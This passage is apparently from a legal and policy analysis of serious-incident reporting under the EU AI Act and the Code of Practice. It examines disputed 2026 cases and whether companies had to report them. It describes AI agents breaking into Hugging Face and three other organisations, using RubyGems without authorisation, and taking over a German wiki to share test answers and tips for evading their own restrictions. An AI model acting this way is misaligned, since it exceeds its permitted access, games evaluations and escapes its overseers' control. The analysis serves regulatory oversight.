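If the clock started only once the provider had established causation, and this took until 15 September, the initial report would be due on 20 September, two weeks after the Code's deadline. Under DIGITALEUROPE's approach to cyber incidents, if a short investigation confirmed the theft on 4 September, the 72 hours would end on 7 September. That is a day after the Code's deadline, even though 72 hours is the shorter limit.

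If the clock starts at suspicion, some reports will turn out to be wrong. If the provider discovers on 15 September that nobody took the weights, it will have reported a theft that never happened. It can correct this in its next update, and Samwald and colleagues specify that the AI Office must handle what it receives under the Act's confidentiality rules. If the theft was real, a two-week delay could do much more harm than a false report, because the thief could have copied the weights and passed them on before the AI Office heard about it.

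## What individual companies signed, refused and reported

Meta refused to sign the Code, which came out on 10 July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn on 18 July that the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and goes far beyond the scope of the Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). In another passage, quoted in Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, he warned that this "over-reach" would hold back European companies that build on frontier models. Neither passage mentions incident reporting, so the statement isn't evidence that Meta objected to it.

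Google signed, but when Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, announced the decision in a blog post on 30 July, he raised concerns about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. He did not list incident reporting as a concern or connect it to trade secrets, though a root cause analysis under Commitment 9 could well contain them.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a day later that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter. It called the copyright provisions over-reach and described other requirements in the Act and the Code as "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It did not mention incident reporting either. Commitment 9 is in the chapter it signed, however, so xAI accepted the same reporting procedure as the full signatories, which included Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. That a company this hostile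 to the rest of the Code accepted Commitment 9 is modest evidence that the incident rules were not what put companies off.

Despite its refusal, Meta is still subject to the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c), which covers any provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Meta says that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the Act's threshold of 10^25. Meta released that model in 2024, so it has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance, but the duty applies immediately to any newer model of this class that it places on the EU market.

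By not signing the Code, Meta avoided its fixed reporting deadlines. If one of its models contributed to a death, Meta would have to report "without undue delay", while xAI would have ten days from learning of its model's involvement. CCIA Europe, to which Meta belongs, had complained that the Code left signatories at a disadvantage. On incident reporting, this is true in that signatories can miss a fixed deadline. But a non-signatory has to persuade the AI Office that its own interpretation of "undue delay" is acceptable, so having no agreed deadline may not be an advantage after a user's death.

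Meta and other companies have signed an agreement to share some safety information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, unauthorised access to models and dangerous capabilities, but the details of how companies use it are unclear. Sharing information this way does not replace reporting to the AI Office, because the information goes to other developers.

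### Hugging Face and Anthropic's three organisations

All the disputed incidents happened after the duty to report took effect but before 2 August 2026, when the Commission could begin fining anyone who failed to report.

OpenAI reported the most serious incident, the July break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already announced that an AI agent system was behind the intrusion, but did not know which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The AI Office would therefore have heard about the break-in without OpenAI's report, but might not have learned whose model was responsible.

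Californian officials said the same event fell below their state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The paper also points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation after a report. Most of the explanation of what went wrong therefore still has to come from the company.

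Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). According to the unsigned article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official said that day that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission "bilaterally" before the incidents became public. "Bilaterally" could equally mean a formal serious incident report or an informal contact such as a phone call.

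### RubyGems

OpenAI did not formally report an earlier incident. In May, some of its agents used RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in ways its operators had not authorised. Independent researchers revealed OpenAI's involvement on 11 September. A week later, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

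The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this, and told the news agency AFP that the agents had only sought internet access for "harmless tasks" and public information. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reported that RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files.

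Since OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in but not this, Euractiv suggested that the company may interpret "serious incident" fairly narrowly. The Act's wording would give that reading some support. A four-day pause in registrations is not an irreversible disruption, even if a software registry counts as critical infrastructure, and deleting files may fall well short of serious harm to property. The events better fit the serious cybersecurity breach in Commitment 9, but whether there was one depends largely on the disputed claim about the security flaw.

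Alternatively, OpenAI may have thought that the Act did not cover its internal training and testing, or it may not have understood in May what its agents had done. It was still investigating in September. Under the Code, when OpenAI linked its agents to the RubyGems incident matters more than when the incident happened. After the researchers published, though, OpenAI could no longer say that it was unaware of the allegation.

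### Whether OpenAI reported the German wiki

Sources conflict about a third incident. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers, and left about 18,000 messages there. The agents used the site to exchange answers to test questions and tips for getting around their own restrictions. Researchers published the story on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day.

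On 7 September, journalists asked the Commission about the hijacked German website. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* reported, citing a spokesperson, that OpenAI had sent a report on the hijacking. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* repeated this. But eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the German site, and linked to its own earlier article about the Commission's warning, which Reuters had also quoted, that incident reports are "not just a tick-box".

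It is not entirely clear from the spokesperson's quoted words whether the Commission had received a report on the wiki incident. Thomas Regnier said that the Commission was "fully aware of the incident" and then added, "We have indeed received an incident report", according to the AFP story in The Star, *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Right after a remark about the wiki, "an incident report" most naturally means a report on the wiki. But the Commission already had OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, and Regnier could have meant that one.

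If OpenAI reported the wiki incident, it reported an event with less obvious damage than RubyGems, which makes it hard to argue that the company reads the duty narrowly. But OpenAI formally reported only one of these three incidents if Euractiv is right.

Hennis, who treated OpenAI's report on the wiki incident as confirmed, argued that the event did not obviously meet the Act's definition. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and filling an old wiki with messages from AI agents fell far short of serious harm to property. Hennis thought OpenAI might have reported it anyway because it had just promised more openness and because, under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That motive is plausible, if OpenAI did file a report.

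Euronews (2026) described the duty as covering "serious incidents such as misalignment incidents". Misalignment is the industry's word for a model acting in ways its developer did not intend. The Act has no such category, and an agent that disobeys instructions for two months does not meet its definition of a serious incident if it causes none of the listed harms.

It is also unclear when the Commission received the report that Regnier mentioned. Reuters had found that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything publicly. If the wiki was a serious incident, the delay could be a problem even if OpenAI eventually reported it. If OpenAI owed a report in the spring and had not sent one after 2 August, the Commission could argue that the breach continued into the period when it can impose fines.

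### OpenAI's framework for misalignment

OpenAI said it treated the cases differently because they were different kinds of event. It handled the Hugging Face case through a traditional security incident procedure and treated the wiki case as an example of misalignment similar to others it had already disclosed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI also said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such cases.

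This distinction makes sense inside a company, where a security team knows what to do when someone breaks into another firm's servers, and researchers who study strange model behaviour usually write it up for other researchers. But the Act defines a serious incident by its harm, so a company that sorts events by type first can miss one it has to report. If an agent in training deletes a hospital's appointment records, the researchers may see an interesting case of misalignment, but the patients who miss treatment have suffered a kind of harm that the Act lists.

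OpenAI announced its new internal framework on 16 September, two days before the RubyGems article. Euractiv reported that OpenAI disclosed further cases of misalignment at the same time and said the framework would speed up incident reporting. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute had looked for information on a serious incident reporting framework at OpenAI and found none, although OpenAI had by then signed the Code, which committed it to having processes for serious incident reporting.

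The framework could make a real difference for incidents that do little or no damage, since Commitment 9 does not require a separate report on near misses. But OpenAI wrote the framework and can change it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that companies generally decide how, when and what to report after AI breakouts.

It also cannot help with incidents the company fails to notice. Outside researchers uncovered both the wiki and the RubyGems case. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has its own whistleblower tool, complaint tool and reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. The whistleblower tool seems the most useful of these for events inside a laboratory, which no customer would see.

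### Whether the Act reaches internal testing

Lawyers disagree about whether companies had to report any of these incidents, because the models were in training or testing. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its release.

Küsters, of the German think tank cep, concluded in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face break-in probably falls outside the reporting duty for this reason. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released, which supports this view.

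DIGITAL SME, an association of small and medium-sized technology companies, pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved and was already on sale in Europe. It said that OpenAI therefore had duties to secure the model and to report serious incidents. This position is unusual among the industry groups that have commented on incident reporting, most of which wanted narrower duties or did not mention them. DIGITAL SME's members are more likely to be victims of such a break-in than to develop the model behind it.

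DIGITAL SME has the better argument on this incident. The exemption covers work on a model before its release, and GPT-5.6 Sol had already been released. Commitment 9 also applies if a signatory's model was involved, even if it was not the main cause. OpenAI could reply that a model running in an internal test is not the product on sale, but that would let a company exempt any released model from the Act by testing it again.

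Bastians and Herbosch likewise argued that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. It would be much harder to argue that an escape involving only unreleased models was reportable, since the company would not have placed any of them on the market.

One possible answer is that the exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", since an agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world. However, Article 3(57) defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data. An accidental escape does not obviously fit this definition, and nobody intended the agent to reach those servers. A court might still decide that the exemption ends where the controlled environment does, because legislators gave research special treatment on the assumption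 that it stays in the laboratory.

The Commission has suggested another answer. It told MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually. Recital 97 of the Act gives this some support. It says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal use that is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights, which implies that they can apply to some internal use. For example, if a company uses an unreleased model to write the code for its public chatbot, the model might be essential to that service. It would be harder to apply the duties on this basis to a model that is only being tested on cybersecurity.

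Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". Lagodinsky wanted the Commission to explain its interpretation soon, and said that the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. Uuk makes a persuasive case for what the law should achieve, but the exemption's wording does not address escapes, and a company facing a fine would rely on that wording.

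OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, which also covers development, so they may still have promised to report incidents involving unreleased models. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, but not simply for breaking a promise in a voluntary code. Meta has made no such promise, so if one of its unreleased models escaped and the exemption applied, the company might not have to report anything to the AI Office.

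### The AI Office's requests for information

The Commission asked companies for information before resolving these questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, according to MLex. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said they did not cover every provider because the Commission had already been in close contact with some developers. The Commission did not name the recipients. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received a request, and none had answered by the time it published.

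In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed in a speech in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use, but did not name either company.

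The Commission then asked both companies more specific questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the Commission did not think the incident reports it had received gave a full count.

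The Commission can also request information about events that a company has decided not to report. It may ask for anything it needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, and it can fine a provider for an incomplete or misleading answer. OpenAI could reasonably argue that RubyGems was not a serious incident, but it would still have to answer a question about what its agents did there. It could refuse only by arguing that the Act does not cover the testing at all, and it would have to make that argument to the Commission, which decides whether to fine it.
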